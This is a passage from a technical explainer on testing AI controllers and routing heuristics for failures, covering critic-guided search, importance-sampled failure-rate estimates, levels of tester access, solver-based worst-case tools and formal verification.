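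With a perfect critic, the quickest way to find a failure would be to run the single worst condition repeatedly until the system failed. A real critic may be wrong about that condition, so Uesato and colleagues draw a fresh batch of conditions before every run and use the one the critic rates worst. The larger the batch, the more the search relies on the critic. With batches of 10,000, they needed a median of 33 runs to make the simulated humanoid fall. The median was 173 runs with batches of 1,000 and 11 with batches of 100,000. They could evidently have relied on the critic more, but a tester cannot know that in advance.

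### Learning from weaker versions of the system

A critic needs examples of failure, which a good system rarely produces. A million runs of the humanoid's controller would yield only about nine falls, so Uesato and colleagues trained the critic on records of earlier, weaker versions. Each record contains the starting pose, whether the humanoid fell, how far the controller's training had progressed, and how much random noise the training algorithm was adding to its actions. They left out the earliest records, from when the humanoid fell very often, and kept the last 200,000 of about 275,000.

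A simple model shows why this can work. Suppose the probability of failure is a product:

$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$

Here g(x) is the difficulty of the starting conditions x, and h(θ) is the weakness of version θ. An early version might fall from a hard pose 20% of the time and from an easy one 2% of the time, while the final version falls 0.02% and 0.002% of the time. The early version falls 1,000 times as often, so the critic can learn which poses are hard from far fewer runs. Its estimate of the final version's weakness may be far off, but that error multiplies every prediction by the same number, so the ranking of poses doesn't change.

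Real systems fit this model only roughly. If training has fixed the old failures and the final version fails in new ways, the critic will direct the search to the wrong places.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car. For the car, the tester sets the shape of the track with 12 numbers, and hitting a wall counts as a failure. The table gives the expected number of runs to the first failure as a median over five separately trained controllers.

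| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Replaying failures from training | No failures found | 10,000 |
| Search guided by the critic | 5 | 33 |

In driving, this cut the expected time from 2.7 hours to 1.1 minutes, or about six minutes with the critic's training included.

Replay is the most informative comparison because it uses the same records without a critic. For the humanoid, replay found failures about ten times as fast as random testing, and the critic found them about 3,000 times as fast. Replay found no failures for one of the five humanoid controllers, which had learned to handle every recorded failure but still fell from other poses. It also found none in driving, where fewer than 20 of the recorded failures were on tracks that the test allowed, and the final controllers handled all of them.

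### STARLA

STARLA, a search-based tester, uses a critic that evaluates a whole run rather than its starting conditions. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues tested it on controllers for Cart-Pole and Mountain Car in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). A run failed if the cart moved too far from the centre in Cart-Pole or the car crossed the left edge in Mountain Car.

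The critic is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its input is a list of the kinds of situation that occurred during the run. STARLA defines these kinds using the controller's estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Two situations are of the same kind if, for every action, the estimate divided by a chosen width d rounds up to the same whole number. With d = 10, a situation with estimates of 42 and 37 is the same kind as one with 49 and 31, since both give 5 and 4.

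Zolfagharian and colleagues describe the critic they built with the help of this grouping as highly accurate. Its accuracy depends heavily on the width, d. For Cart-Pole, the critic learned from 2,111 runs, of which 733 failed. Most were random runs of the finished controller, and the rest came from its training, with later runs more likely to be included. At d = 0.005 there were 195,073 kinds of situation, far too many to learn from, and the critic's accuracy was 63%, about the same as always predicting a pass.

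The critic guides a genetic algorithm that edits recorded runs. If two runs pass through the same kind of situation, the algorithm can join the start of one to the end of the other. It can also alter a situation slightly, for example by tilting the pole, and run the controller from there. The search favours runs with a low reward, a high predicted probability of failure, or actions that the controller chose by a narrow margin.

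A joined run is hypothetical until the harness executes it at the end of the search. If the controller then chooses a different action from the recorded one, the harness gives it the recorded situation as input instead of the real one. If the controller's action still differs, the harness discards the test.

The table compares STARLA with random testing on equal budgets. For each task, the smaller budget excludes the random runs that start STARLA's search, and the larger includes them.

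| Task | Runs executed | Failures, STARLA | Failures, random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Cart-Pole | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| Mountain Car | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
| Mountain Car | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

STARLA found between 11% and 32% more failures than random testing. However, random testing already made the Cart-Pole controller fail in a third of runs and the Mountain Car controller in 13%, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare failures. Some of the failures STARLA found may also depend on the harness replacing the controller's observations. None of the study's three research questions separates the critic's contribution from that of the other two goals. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) describes STARLA but compares other testers, so it doesn't provide an independent check.

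### Indago

Indago returns to predicting failure from the starting conditions, but searches for conditions likely to cause failure instead of picking from a random batch. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) applies it to three controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In Parking, a car has to reach a given space, and the conditions are the target space, the car's position and heading, and which spaces are occupied. In Humanoid, the conditions are the robot's 47 initial joint positions and velocities. In Driving, the conditions describe the shape of a road.

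The critic is a small neural network that learns from the controller's training records. Failures are scarce in those records too, so Biagiola and Tonella give each failure more weight during the critic's training:

$\text{weight of a class} = \frac{\text{all records}}{2 \times \text{records in that class}}$

With 10,000 records and 200 failures, each failure gets a weight of 25 and each pass gets 0.51. The two classes then have equal total weight, so the network can't do well by always predicting a pass.

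False alarms waste runs, so they chose the critic with the highest precision (the share of predicted failures that are real) among those that caught at least 10% of the failures. In Parking, 24% of the chosen critic's predicted failures were real, and it caught 17% of all failures. The figures for Driving were 25% and 12%, and for Humanoid 62% and 48%. They chose and measured the critic on the same data, so these figures are probably a little optimistic. A critic that misses most failures can still be useful, because the search needs to find only some of them.

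The search starts from a recorded failure or a random condition and changes it to raise the predicted probability of failure. One version uses hill climbing and another uses a genetic algorithm. In the best settings, Indago calculates which condition most affects the prediction and changes that one. The harness runs only the final result of each search.

The table gives the average number of failures in 100 tests. Both Indago searches shown start from recorded failures. In Humanoid and Driving, where the same test can end differently from run to run, a test counts as a failure if the controller fails in more than half of ten runs.

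| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uesato and colleagues' random batch, ranked by the critic | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replaying failures from training | 31 | 1 | 13 |

Biagiola and Tonella prefer hill climbing because its failures were more varied. They report that hill climbing found 50% more failures than the ranked batch on average, but the whole gain came from Humanoid and Driving. In Parking, replaying old failures beat both versions of Indago, so it makes sense to replay them before training a critic. After further training, the controllers learned to handle all of the failures, so none of them came from an impossible task.

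Biagiola and Tonella also tried controllers with very few recorded failures, 17 in Parking and 13 in Driving. For these, they trained the critic to predict a continuous measure of how close each run came to failing. With this critic, hill climbing from random conditions found 10 failures in Driving and 12 in Humanoid, compared with 3 in each with a pass/fail critic. In Parking, it found 3 with either critic. The measure there was how long the car took to park, which may be long only because the car started far from its space.

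### Old records and repeated failures

Xu and colleagues have since tested Indago's critic again on the same three tasks and found two problems with the original evaluation.

One problem is that the training records describe earlier versions of the controller. When Xu and colleagues ran the final controllers on the recorded conditions, the controllers passed roughly 60% of the recorded failures in Parking and Humanoid and nearly 40% in Driving. They also failed in some conditions that earlier versions had passed. Chance explains part of this, since the Humanoid and Driving simulators can give different results for the same test. But measuring a critic against the old outcomes still counts some predictions of failure as correct when the final controller no longer fails.

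The other problem is that a search that starts from known failures may return those same failures, because Indago's algorithms keep a starting condition if no change improves on it. Xu and colleagues therefore count only failures absent from the training records. The next table gives the average number of these new failures in 50 tests. Indago's critic guided all three searches.

| Search | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
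|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking a random batch | 2.0 | 11.6 | 4.2 |
| Genetic algorithm from known failures | 5.4 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| Hill climbing from known failures | 4.8 | 10.8 | 5.7 |

In Driving, the genetic algorithm was the best method in the original study but found almost no new failures here. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the training records and number of tests differ, but the change suggests that many of the original 42 failures were repeats. Searching from known failures still helps in Parking, but in Humanoid the simple ranked batch does at least as well. Random testing found fewer than one new failure in Parking and Driving and at most four in Humanoid. All three searches beat it in Parking and Humanoid, but only ranking and hill climbing beat it in Driving.

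*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) describes *INDAGO-Nexus*, a successor to Indago that searches for conditions that differ from one another and have a high predicted probability of failure. In Xu and colleagues' Parking test, INDAGO-Nexus found 5.7 new failures, only slightly more than the 5.4 found by Indago's critic with a plain genetic algorithm.

Training ten critics and averaging their predictions improves the search. With ten copies of Indago's critic instead of one, the genetic algorithm found 11.2 new failures in Parking, up from 5.4; hill climbing found 17.6 in Humanoid, up from 10.8; and ranking found 6.4 in Driving, up from 4.2. This adds little training time, since each critic takes less than ten minutes to train.

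Indago keeps only the starting conditions and outcome from each training record, while DreamTest, Xu and colleagues' own critic, also learns from every step in between. Given new conditions, DreamTest simulates a run by repeatedly predicting the controller's next action and the resulting state. At each step it also predicts the probability that the run ends there and, if it does, the probability that it ends in failure. Suppose a run has a 10% chance of ending at step 1, with a 90% chance of failure if it does, and otherwise ends at step 2, with a 20% chance of failure. The score is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. DreamTest averages this score over several simulated runs.

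Ten DreamTest critics with the best search for each task found 14.5 new failures in Parking, 21.5 in Humanoid and 12.2 in Driving. The best results with any other critic were 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, although the difference in Humanoid could be due to chance. When Xu and colleagues removed the step-by-step simulation, predictions became much worse in Driving and slightly worse in Parking. They hardly changed in Humanoid, because the robot's starting pose largely determines whether it falls.

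Even DreamTest's ranking is far from perfect. In Parking, DreamTest scored 0.120 and Indago's critic scored 0.061, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order scores the failure rate, which is 0.014. In Humanoid and Driving, a simple polynomial formula ranked conditions better than Indago's neural network. According to Xu and colleagues, Bartlett and colleagues compared five kinds of critic in 2026 and found that the best one depends on the task. Several are therefore worth trying on held-out records before the search begins.

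### Calibration and uncertainty

A critic is calibrated if its predictions match how often the system fails, so that about 10% of the conditions it rates at 10% end in failure. A critic can rank conditions by risk without being calibrated, and Xu and colleagues use DreamTest's scores only for ranking. They train the critic on a higher proportion of failures than the system normally produces, so its scores may not match actual failure rates.

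Giving failures extra weight has the same effect, but the tester can largely undo it. The odds of failure are the probability of failure divided by the probability of a pass. With a weight of 25 on failures and 0.51 on passes, the critic learns odds about 49 times too high. Dividing the predicted odds by 49 turns a predicted 50% into 2% and a predicted 90% into 16%. This does not correct for records from weaker versions of the system, which usually make the critic predict too many failures, as Uesato and colleagues point out. To correct for those, the tester has to run the final system on conditions across the whole range of predictions and compare the results with the predictions.

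A low prediction can mean that the system has passed many similar tests, or that the critic has never met anything similar. Uesato and colleagues built this distinction into the humanoid's critic. It finds the 32 recorded poses most similar to the new one, gives each a weight w that grows with similarity, and predicts

$\frac{b + \text{sum of } w \text{ over the falls}}{2b + \text{sum of all } w}$

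where b is a small number set during training. Suppose b is 0.1. If all 32 poses are close, with a total weight of 20, and none led to a fall, the prediction is 0.1 / 20.2, or 0.5%. If the new pose resembles nothing in the records, the weights are close to zero and the prediction is about 0.1 / 0.2, or 50%. The search will therefore try unfamiliar poses instead of assuming that they are safe.

Another option is to train several critics and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. The search can then rank each condition by the average of their predictions plus κ times the spread, where κ sets the weight given to uncertainty.

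| Condition | Average prediction | Spread | Rank score, κ = 0 | Rank score, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The search runs the familiar condition, which is more likely to fail, when κ is 0, and the unfamiliar one, from which the critics learn more, when κ is 1. A high κ makes sense early, when one result can improve many later choices, and a low κ for the last few runs. To locate the limit of acceptable performance, a tester needs a different rule that favours predictions close to that limit.

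Xu and colleagues average their ten critics' predictions and do not use the disagreement among them. In *Surrogate Reloaded*, Montero González (2025) proposes using a single Bayesian neural network as the critic. It learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of one value, so it can estimate how uncertain its predictions are.

Relying too heavily on an accurate critic can narrow the search. In Driving, the genetic algorithm guided by ten DreamTest critics found 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33 of them were exact repeats of known ones. Less accurate critics led to more varied failures. Xu and colleagues suggest that the noise in these critics' predictions pushed the search away from known roads.

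### Estimating the overall failure rate

A search that favours bad conditions will make the system fail far more often than it would in use. The tester can correct for this by giving each result a weight, a technique called importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of condition x in the operating distribution, q(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) the system's probability of failure there. The overall failure rate is

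$P = \sum_x p(x) f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)$

The second form is the average, over tests drawn from q, of the outcome multiplied by p/q. The tester counts each failure as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, adds these up and divides by the number of tests. A failure in a condition that is 50 times as common in the test as in use counts as 1/50. On average this gives the right failure rate, provided q is above zero wherever the system can fail in use.

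Suppose region A makes up 1% of operation and the system fails there 5% of the time, but never fails elsewhere. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. If we run 1,000 random tests, the probability that none fail is 0.9995^1000, or about 0.61. If any fail, the estimated failure rate is at least 0.001, twice the true rate.

Now suppose the tester draws half of the thousand tests from A. The weight of a failure in A is 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. About 500 × 0.05 = 25 tests fail, so the estimate is 25 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.0005. The number of failures would typically vary by about 5 by chance, which changes the estimate by about 0.0001. Random testing would need about 51,000 tests to be this precise.

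### Choosing which tests to favour

The best q makes the estimate vary as little as possible from one set of tests to the next. The variance of a single weighted result is the average of its square minus P². An outcome is either 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing, and the average square is

$\sum_x q(x)\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)^2 f(x) = \sum_x \frac{p(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}$

Because the values of q add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

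$\left(\sum_x p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}\right)^2 \le \sum_x \frac{p(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}$

The left side doesn't depend on q, so the best q makes the two sides equal, which happens when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). If the system is 100 times as likely to fail under one condition as under another, and the two are equally common in use, the tester should run the first ten times as often.

If every condition has some chance of failing, making q proportional to p(x)f(x), without the square root, gives exactly the same variance as random testing. The average square is P times the sum of p(x) over every condition that can fail, and here that sum is 1. The search finds many more failures, but occasional failures in low-risk conditions have such large weights that they cancel the benefit.

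The best q also depends heavily on how often the system fails in conditions that look safe. Suppose the system in the example also fails once in 10,000 runs outside A. Then p√f is 0.01 × √0.05 = 0.0022 for A and 0.99 × √0.0001 = 0.0099 for the rest, so only 18% of the tests should come from A. With this choice, the estimate still needs about a quarter as many tests as random testing. With half the tests from A, it needs about a third as many, compared with about a fiftieth when the system never failed outside A.

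In practice, the tester has only the critic's prediction of f. To draw tests from the right q, Uesato and colleagues use a simple procedure:

1. Draw a condition from the operating distribution.
2. Keep it with probability √f. For example, keep a condition with a predicted failure probability of 4% one time in five.
3. Repeat until a condition is kept, then run it.
4. If it fails, add 1/√f to a running total.
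5. At the end, divide the total by the number of runs and multiply by the average of √f over a large random sample of conditions.

The sample in the last step needs only predictions, so drawing it takes almost no compute. Picking the worst condition from each batch wouldn't work, because the tester wouldn't know how likely each condition was to be picked. Only the relative sizes of the predictions matter, since doubling all of them leaves q unchanged. Giving failures extra weight when training the critic distorts those relative sizes, so a tester who did this should correct the predictions before sampling.

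Uesato and colleagues measured how many runs critic-guided testing needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. In driving, it needed 750 runs, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 compared with 510,000, a 34-fold reduction. This is much smaller than the 3,000-fold reduction for finding a first failure, because the estimate has to account for every kind of failure.

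They also used the method to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid's controller. After 500,000 runs, random testing had found no failures in 36 of the versions, so it could not rank those 36. The weighted method picked a version more than three times as reliable as a random choice among them would be on average. Reliability had not improved steadily during training, so the final version was not a safe default either.

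### When the critic rules out a region that fails

Suppose there is also a region B, which makes up 2% of operation and where the system fails 2% of the time. This adds 0.0004 to the failure rate, for a true total of 0.0009. If the critic predicts that the system never fails in B, q is zero there, and the search never runs a test in B. More tests then make the estimate look more precise, but it stays close to 0.0005.

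The tester can limit the weights by drawing a fixed share λ of the tests from the operating distribution. Every condition x then has a probability of at least λp(x) of being tested on each run, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. If λ is one half, no failure has a weight above 2, and the variance is at most about twice that of random testing with the same number of runs.

Suppose the critic sends 500 of the 1,000 tests to A and the other 500 are random. The overall probability of testing A is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505, so a failure there has a weight of 0.0198. The probability of testing B is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, so a failure there has a weight of 2. On average, the tests find 25.25 failures in A and 0.2 in B, and the estimate is

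$\frac{25.25 \times 0.0198 + 0.2 \times 2}{1{,}000} = 0.0009$

This is correct on average, but any one set of tests can mislead. There is an 82% chance that none of the tests fails in B, in which case the estimate is still about 0.0005. If one does fail there, its large weight raises the estimate to about 0.0025, which shows that the critic has missed something. The tester should then retrain the critic with that failure included and draw new tests.

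As a slightly different safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing and the weighted method side by side. If random testing finds several failures, the tester uses the estimate from random testing. Otherwise, the tester uses the weighted estimate. This takes at most about twice as many runs as random testing alone, but it gives little protection against a rare failure that the critic has missed. In this example, 500 random tests would find no failures 64% of the time, and the tester would then report the weighted estimate, which is too low.

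The tester would need about 7,500 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure in B. If the tester runs only 500 and sees no failures outside A, they can say with 95% confidence only that such failures occur in less than about 0.6% of operation, a limit 12 times the estimate of 0.0005. The test report should give that limit next to the estimate.

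## What black-box, grey-box and white-box access add

How quickly a search finds failures depends partly on how much of the system the tester can see. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and receive answers. Grey-box access adds some inside information, such as confidence scores, logs, training data or source code. White-box access includes the model's weights. The tester can use these to calculate gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes.

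| Access | What the tester gets | What the critic can learn from | What the adversary can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers | Conditions and scores of past runs | Propose a test and wait for its score |
| Grey-box | Also confidence scores, logs, training data or source code | Also confidence, and records of weaker versions | Also start from old failures, or from inputs that trigger a chosen branch of the code |
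| White-box | Also weights and gradients | Also activity inside the model | Also calculate which small change does most harm |

With confidence scores, the critic can learn from near misses even when every answer is correct. But these scores can mislead, because a brittle model may classify one image correctly with 99% confidence and misclassify another that looks identical.

Training records are often the most valuable part of grey-box access, and the critics built by Uesato and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues depended on them. Access also affects how runs can be scored. Gross and colleagues point out that some pass/fail rules need only the observations and actions from a run, while others need the controller's internal states.

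Researchers draw the lines between the levels differently. Kang and colleagues call STARLA a "data-box" method, which suits it because it learns from a controller's runs and reward estimates without using its weights. They class gradient-based attacks as white-box testing. Alizadeh and colleagues call access to gradients or source code grey-box, and keep "white-box" for tools that need an exact mathematical description of the system. However, a heading in their results groups a source-code tool with the white-box ones. Anyone who publishes test results should therefore list what the testers could access, because the label alone is ambiguous.

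### What a gradient saves

Take a linear classifier with three inputs, whose weights are 2, −1 and 0.5. Its margin, the amount by which the right answer is ahead, is 0.6. The weights are the gradient, and their signs tell the adversary which way to push: lower the first input, raise the second and lower the third. If each input moves by e, the margin falls by

$2e + 1e + 0.5e = 3.5e$

The decision flips when 3.5e reaches 0.6, which is at e ≈ 0.17.

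A tester who doesn't know the weights has to guess which direction to move each input. With three inputs there are eight combinations of directions, and at e = 0.18 only one of them flips the decision. The next most damaging combination lowers the margin by only 2.5 × 0.18 = 0.45.

Random changes become much less effective as the number of inputs grows. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If all the weights are the same size, pushing every number in its worst direction adds up 150,528 small effects. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the total is typically about as large as 388 of them, the square root of 150,528. A random change would have to be about 388 times as large to do the same damage.

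In a neural network, the gradient is accurate only near the current input, so the adversary takes a small step, recalculates the gradient and steps again. With white-box access, each gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Without it, the tester can estimate the gradient by finite differences, running the original image once and then running it again with a slight change to each of its 150,528 numbers in turn, for a total of 150,529 queries. At 10 milliseconds a query, one gradient takes about 25 minutes and a hundred steps take about 42 hours.

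Finite differences also need a continuous output. If the system returns only a label, almost every tiny change to the input leaves the label unchanged, so the estimated gradient is zero. Confidence scores remove this problem, so they can be more useful to the adversary than they first appear.

Some estimates need fewer queries. If the tester changes the image in 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels, 50 queries are enough, but the result is much coarser. The Department of Defense describes a related technique, LIME, which needs no access to the model's internals. It runs the model on altered copies of an input and fits a simple regression to the outputs, and the slopes show roughly which parts of the input matter. A tester can also take the gradient of the critic, which is always white-box to the person who trained it, but this gradient is only as good as the critic's predictions.

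The saving is small when the test has few conditions. Uesato and colleagues described a racing track with 12 numbers, so finite differences would take only 13 runs. Gradients are also harder to use when a system responds over many steps. The gradient of a driving network shows which change to the camera image would alter the steering most, but the tester wants to know which change would cause a collision. That requires gradients through the simulator as well, which many simulators cannot supply.

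Gradients also help estimate how often a model fails. In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) write that earlier statistical methods for rare failures treated the classifier as a black box. Their estimator uses gradients to measure the probability that random corruption of the input makes a network fail, and they describe it as highly efficient.

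### Three tools on the same routing rule

Demand pinning, a traffic-routing rule that Microsoft has used on its own network, allows a comparison of all three levels of access on one system. The rule sends every demand at or below a threshold along its shortest path and then routes the larger demands as well as it can. Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*, give a small example in which the rule performs badly. Links from site 1 to site 2 and from site 2 to site 3 can each carry 100 units, and a longer route from 1 to 3 can carry 50.

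| Demand | Size | Routed by the rule | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 to site 3 | 50 | 50, through site 2 | 50, by the longer route |
| Site 1 to site 2 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Site 2 to site 3 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 250 | 150 | 250 |

The threshold is 50, so the rule pins the smallest demand to the shortest path, where it takes capacity from both of the others.

Their tool, MetaOpt, is white-box in the strict sense. The tester writes both the rule and the best possible routing as mathematical problems, and MetaOpt looks for the demands that maximise the gap between them. This puts one optimisation inside another, which standard solvers can't handle. MetaOpt therefore replaces an inner problem with equations and inequalities that hold only at its best solution, and passes the resulting single problem to a solver. If the solver runs to completion on the full problem, it has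 found the largest possible gap.

To handle large networks, MetaOpt has to limit each demand to a few values, such as zero, the threshold and the maximum, and divide the network into parts. The gap it reports is then only a lower bound on the worst case. Even so, it found gaps 1.7 to 17 times as large as those the best black-box search found.

Karimi, Kakarla and colleagues (2026), in *Heuristic Analysis from Source Code via Symbolic-Guided Optimization*, built a tool that needs less. They argue that writing a rule as mathematics takes expertise that most network operators lack. Selecting the largest 20% of demands, for instance, takes three lines of code, but in MetaOpt the tester has to write the sorting itself as constraints. Their tool, MetaEase, reads the rule's source code instead, although it still works best with a mathematical model of the ideal solution. It works in three steps:

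1. A program called KLEE analyses the code and produces one input for each route through its branches.
2. From each of these inputs, MetaEase runs the rule on 100 nearby inputs and fits a smooth surface to the results. This surface is a small, local critic.
3. MetaEase uses the slope of the surface to move towards a larger gap. It refits the surface whenever the search leaves the area, and avoids steps that would cross into a different branch.

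Access to the code helps mainly by showing where to start the search. In Karimi and colleagues' tests, demands ranged up to twice the average link capacity and the threshold was 5% of that capacity, so a random demand had a 2.5% chance of being small enough to pin. On B4, a network with 12 sites and 132 demands, a random input would pin about three demands. Random sampling would almost never produce an input that pins half of them, but anyone who has read the code knows that the threshold matters. Across their tests, starting from the code's branches gave gaps up to 44 times as large as starting at random.

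Alizadeh and colleagues then ran LENS, their black-box search, on demand pinning in B4. It found the same gap as MetaOpt, but more slowly. Its gap was 3.75 times as large as MetaEase's and 7.3 times as large as the best simple search's in the same time. The table converts these ratios into shares of MetaOpt's gap and adds the result from MetaEase's developers.

| Tool | What it needs | Share of MetaOpt's gap, Alizadeh and colleagues | Share of MetaOpt's gap, Karimi and colleagues |
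|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOpt | Mathematical model | 100% | 100% |
| MetaEase | Source code | 27% | 100% |
| LENS | Outputs | 100% | Not tested |
| Best simple search | Outputs | 14% | Less than MetaEase |

The two results for MetaEase are hard to reconcile. Alizadeh and colleagues allowed four paths for each pair of sites and capped demands at half the average link capacity, while Karimi and colleagues allowed every path and demands up to four times as large. Neither group explains why these differences should matter so much. Namyar worked on all three tools, so unfamiliarity with the rival tools is an unlikely cause. For now, the 3.75 is best read as a result for one configuration. On other networks, Karimi and colleagues found that MetaEase reached 63% to 100% of MetaOpt's gap.

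LENS matched MetaOpt's result, which shows that a search without access to a system's internals can find the true worst case. Confirming this required a white-box tool that could compute the worst case.

But demand pinning is only one rule, and its weakness is simple. Namyar and colleagues found that it does badly when small demands have to travel a long way, and they cut its gap to less than a tenth of its original size by pinning only demands with short paths. An adversary that edits many demands at once can learn such a pattern from scores alone. Other systems may fail only when dozens of values occur in an exact combination, and a solver that works from the equations could keep a large advantage on those systems. B4 is also small enough for MetaOpt to solve well.

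Results for learned controllers are mixed. Karimi and colleagues tested DOTE, a neural network that routes traffic, after training it to 99.95% accuracy. MetaEase found a gap of 73.1% of link capacity, and a grey-box analyser designed for neural networks found 71.8%. Random search, which had no access to the network's internals, found 63.0%, or 86% of the best result. Extra access adds little when bad inputs are this common. Namyar, Schapira and colleagues had proposed the grey-box analyser in *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems* so that operators would not need an exact model of every component.

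Teal, another learned routing program, uses a neural network to propose a routing, then a repeated calculation to repair any part that exceeds the links' capacity. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, MetaOpt cannot express this combination and the gradient-based analyser cannot handle it. They make no such claim about MetaEase and report no test of it on Teal. LENS needs only Teal's outputs, and found the gap of 9.4% under realistic limits. Without a white-box result for comparison, the tester can't know whether 9.4% is close to the worst case or a small fraction of it.

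### What a proof adds

A search can find failures, but it can't prove that a system never fails, however long it runs. Formal verification can prove this for some models and some questions. In the simplest case, the linear classifier, the margin is at least 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25 if no input changes by more than 0.1. This calculation covers every change within that limit, whereas testing covers only the changes tried.

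MetaOpt can give proofs of this kind for a rule that packs items into bins. Among inputs whose best packing uses six bins, MetaOpt found one on which the rule needs eight, and proved that none needs more. With at most 14 items, and sizes in steps of 1% of a bin, the worst it found was seven bins, but a search that stalled at seven could not have ruled out eight.

Neural networks are harder to verify because they are not linear. A common type of unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input through unchanged. Each unit is either off or on, and the network is linear only across inputs where no unit switches. An exact verifier may have to consider every combination of off and on units, which means four combinations for two units and more than a million for 20. Good verifiers rule out many combinations at once, but the number left to check still grows quickly as units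 are added.

A faster approach calculates limits on each unit separately, but these limits can be too loose. Suppose the output is 0.5 + a − b, where a and b both equal x, and x lies between 0 and 1, so the output is always 0.5. A verifier that uses only the separate ranges of a and b, each from 0 to 1, calculates that the output lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so it cannot prove that the output is positive. If it divides the range of x into quarters and checks each one, the lower limit rises to 0.25 and the proof succeeds. With ten inputs, dividing each range into quarters gives 1,048,576 pieces to check.

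In the largest example in the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, a tool called Neurify verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons. Networks of that size are useful in some safety-critical systems, but large language models are orders of magnitude larger. Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) call it intractable to turn a model with billions of parameters, together with the program around it, into a formal description. One of the controllers they tested was built on a model with eight billion parameters.

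Verification has limits besides size. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but many models use low-precision numbers. In a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values just above 1 are about 0.001 apart. Rounding inside the network could therefore exceed a proven margin of 0.0002, and the deployed model could fail on inputs where the proof rules out failure. The property being proved must also be stated mathematically. This is easy for "no pixel changes by more than 0.1" but hard for "there is rain on the lens", because the verifier would need an exact description of how rain changes the image.

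Search and proof work well together on models small enough for both. If a search finds an error of 12% and a verifier proves that no error exceeds 20%, the worst-case error is between 12% and 20%, and more work on either the search or the proof narrows that range. Searching first makes sense because a single failure disproves a claim of safety, so there is no need to try to prove it.

### Getting access, and keeping it

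Contracts signed long before testing begins often determine whether the tester gets any of this access. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, warn that proprietary concerns can turn an otherwise transparent system into a black box for its testers, and report that this had already happened with several military systems. They recommend that testers obtain rights to the decision-making software and the data it generates.

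Developers may regard training data, synthetic data and details of the model as trade secrets. The Department of Defense suggests asking for bids at several levels of disclosure and having testers estimate what each level would save. If training records would cut a search from 10,000 runs to 1,000, and each run costs $20, the records are worth up to $180,000 to the buyer, who can use that figure in negotiations. Early requests for information are a good place to raise the subject because they shape what bidders expect to share.

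Diagnostic tools need the same attention. Developers often remove them before a system goes into use, to reduce weight, power use or cooling needs. Without them, a tester may see that a vehicle stopped in time but not whether it detected the pedestrian or braked for a shadow. The pass suggests that the vehicle will stop for the next pedestrian only if it detected this one.

The contract should also cover later versions of the model. According to the Department of Defense, a model's performance changes every time developers retrain it, and usually nobody can predict by how much. A gradient or a proof applies to one set of weights, so a single delivery soon goes out of date.

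A tester who uses a model hosted by another company may not know when it changes. The company can alter the weights, the hidden instructions or the way the model chooses its words without changing the address the tester queries. The critic then learns from a mixture of two systems, and stored scores may belong to the old one. To detect such changes, the harness can repeat a fixed set of tests every day. If the system normally fails about 5 of 50 and one day fails 15, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the tester should stop and find out what changed. Tests close to the pass/fail limit are the most useful, because a small change in the model is most likely to alter their results. If the company offers a fixed version of the model, the tester should use it.

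White-box access adds the risk that the adversary will find failures that no real sensor would produce. Suppose a gradient-based search flips a decision by changing every pixel by 0.3 of a brightness level. An ordinary camera records whole levels from 0 to 255, so rounding removes the change. A larger change might survive rounding but still require thousands of neighbouring pixels to brighten or darken independently, which fog, glare and dirt do not cause.

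Such a failure is still evidence that the model is brittle, and it may matter if an attacker can alter the image after the camera has recorded it. The tester can check whether it matters in ordinary use by passing the altered image through a simulated camera and running the whole system again. If the failure disappears, the tester can still use it to start a black-box search that varies only physical conditions, such as the angle of the sun or the paint on a sign, and scores the complete system's behaviour.

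## Finding the boundary of acceptable performance

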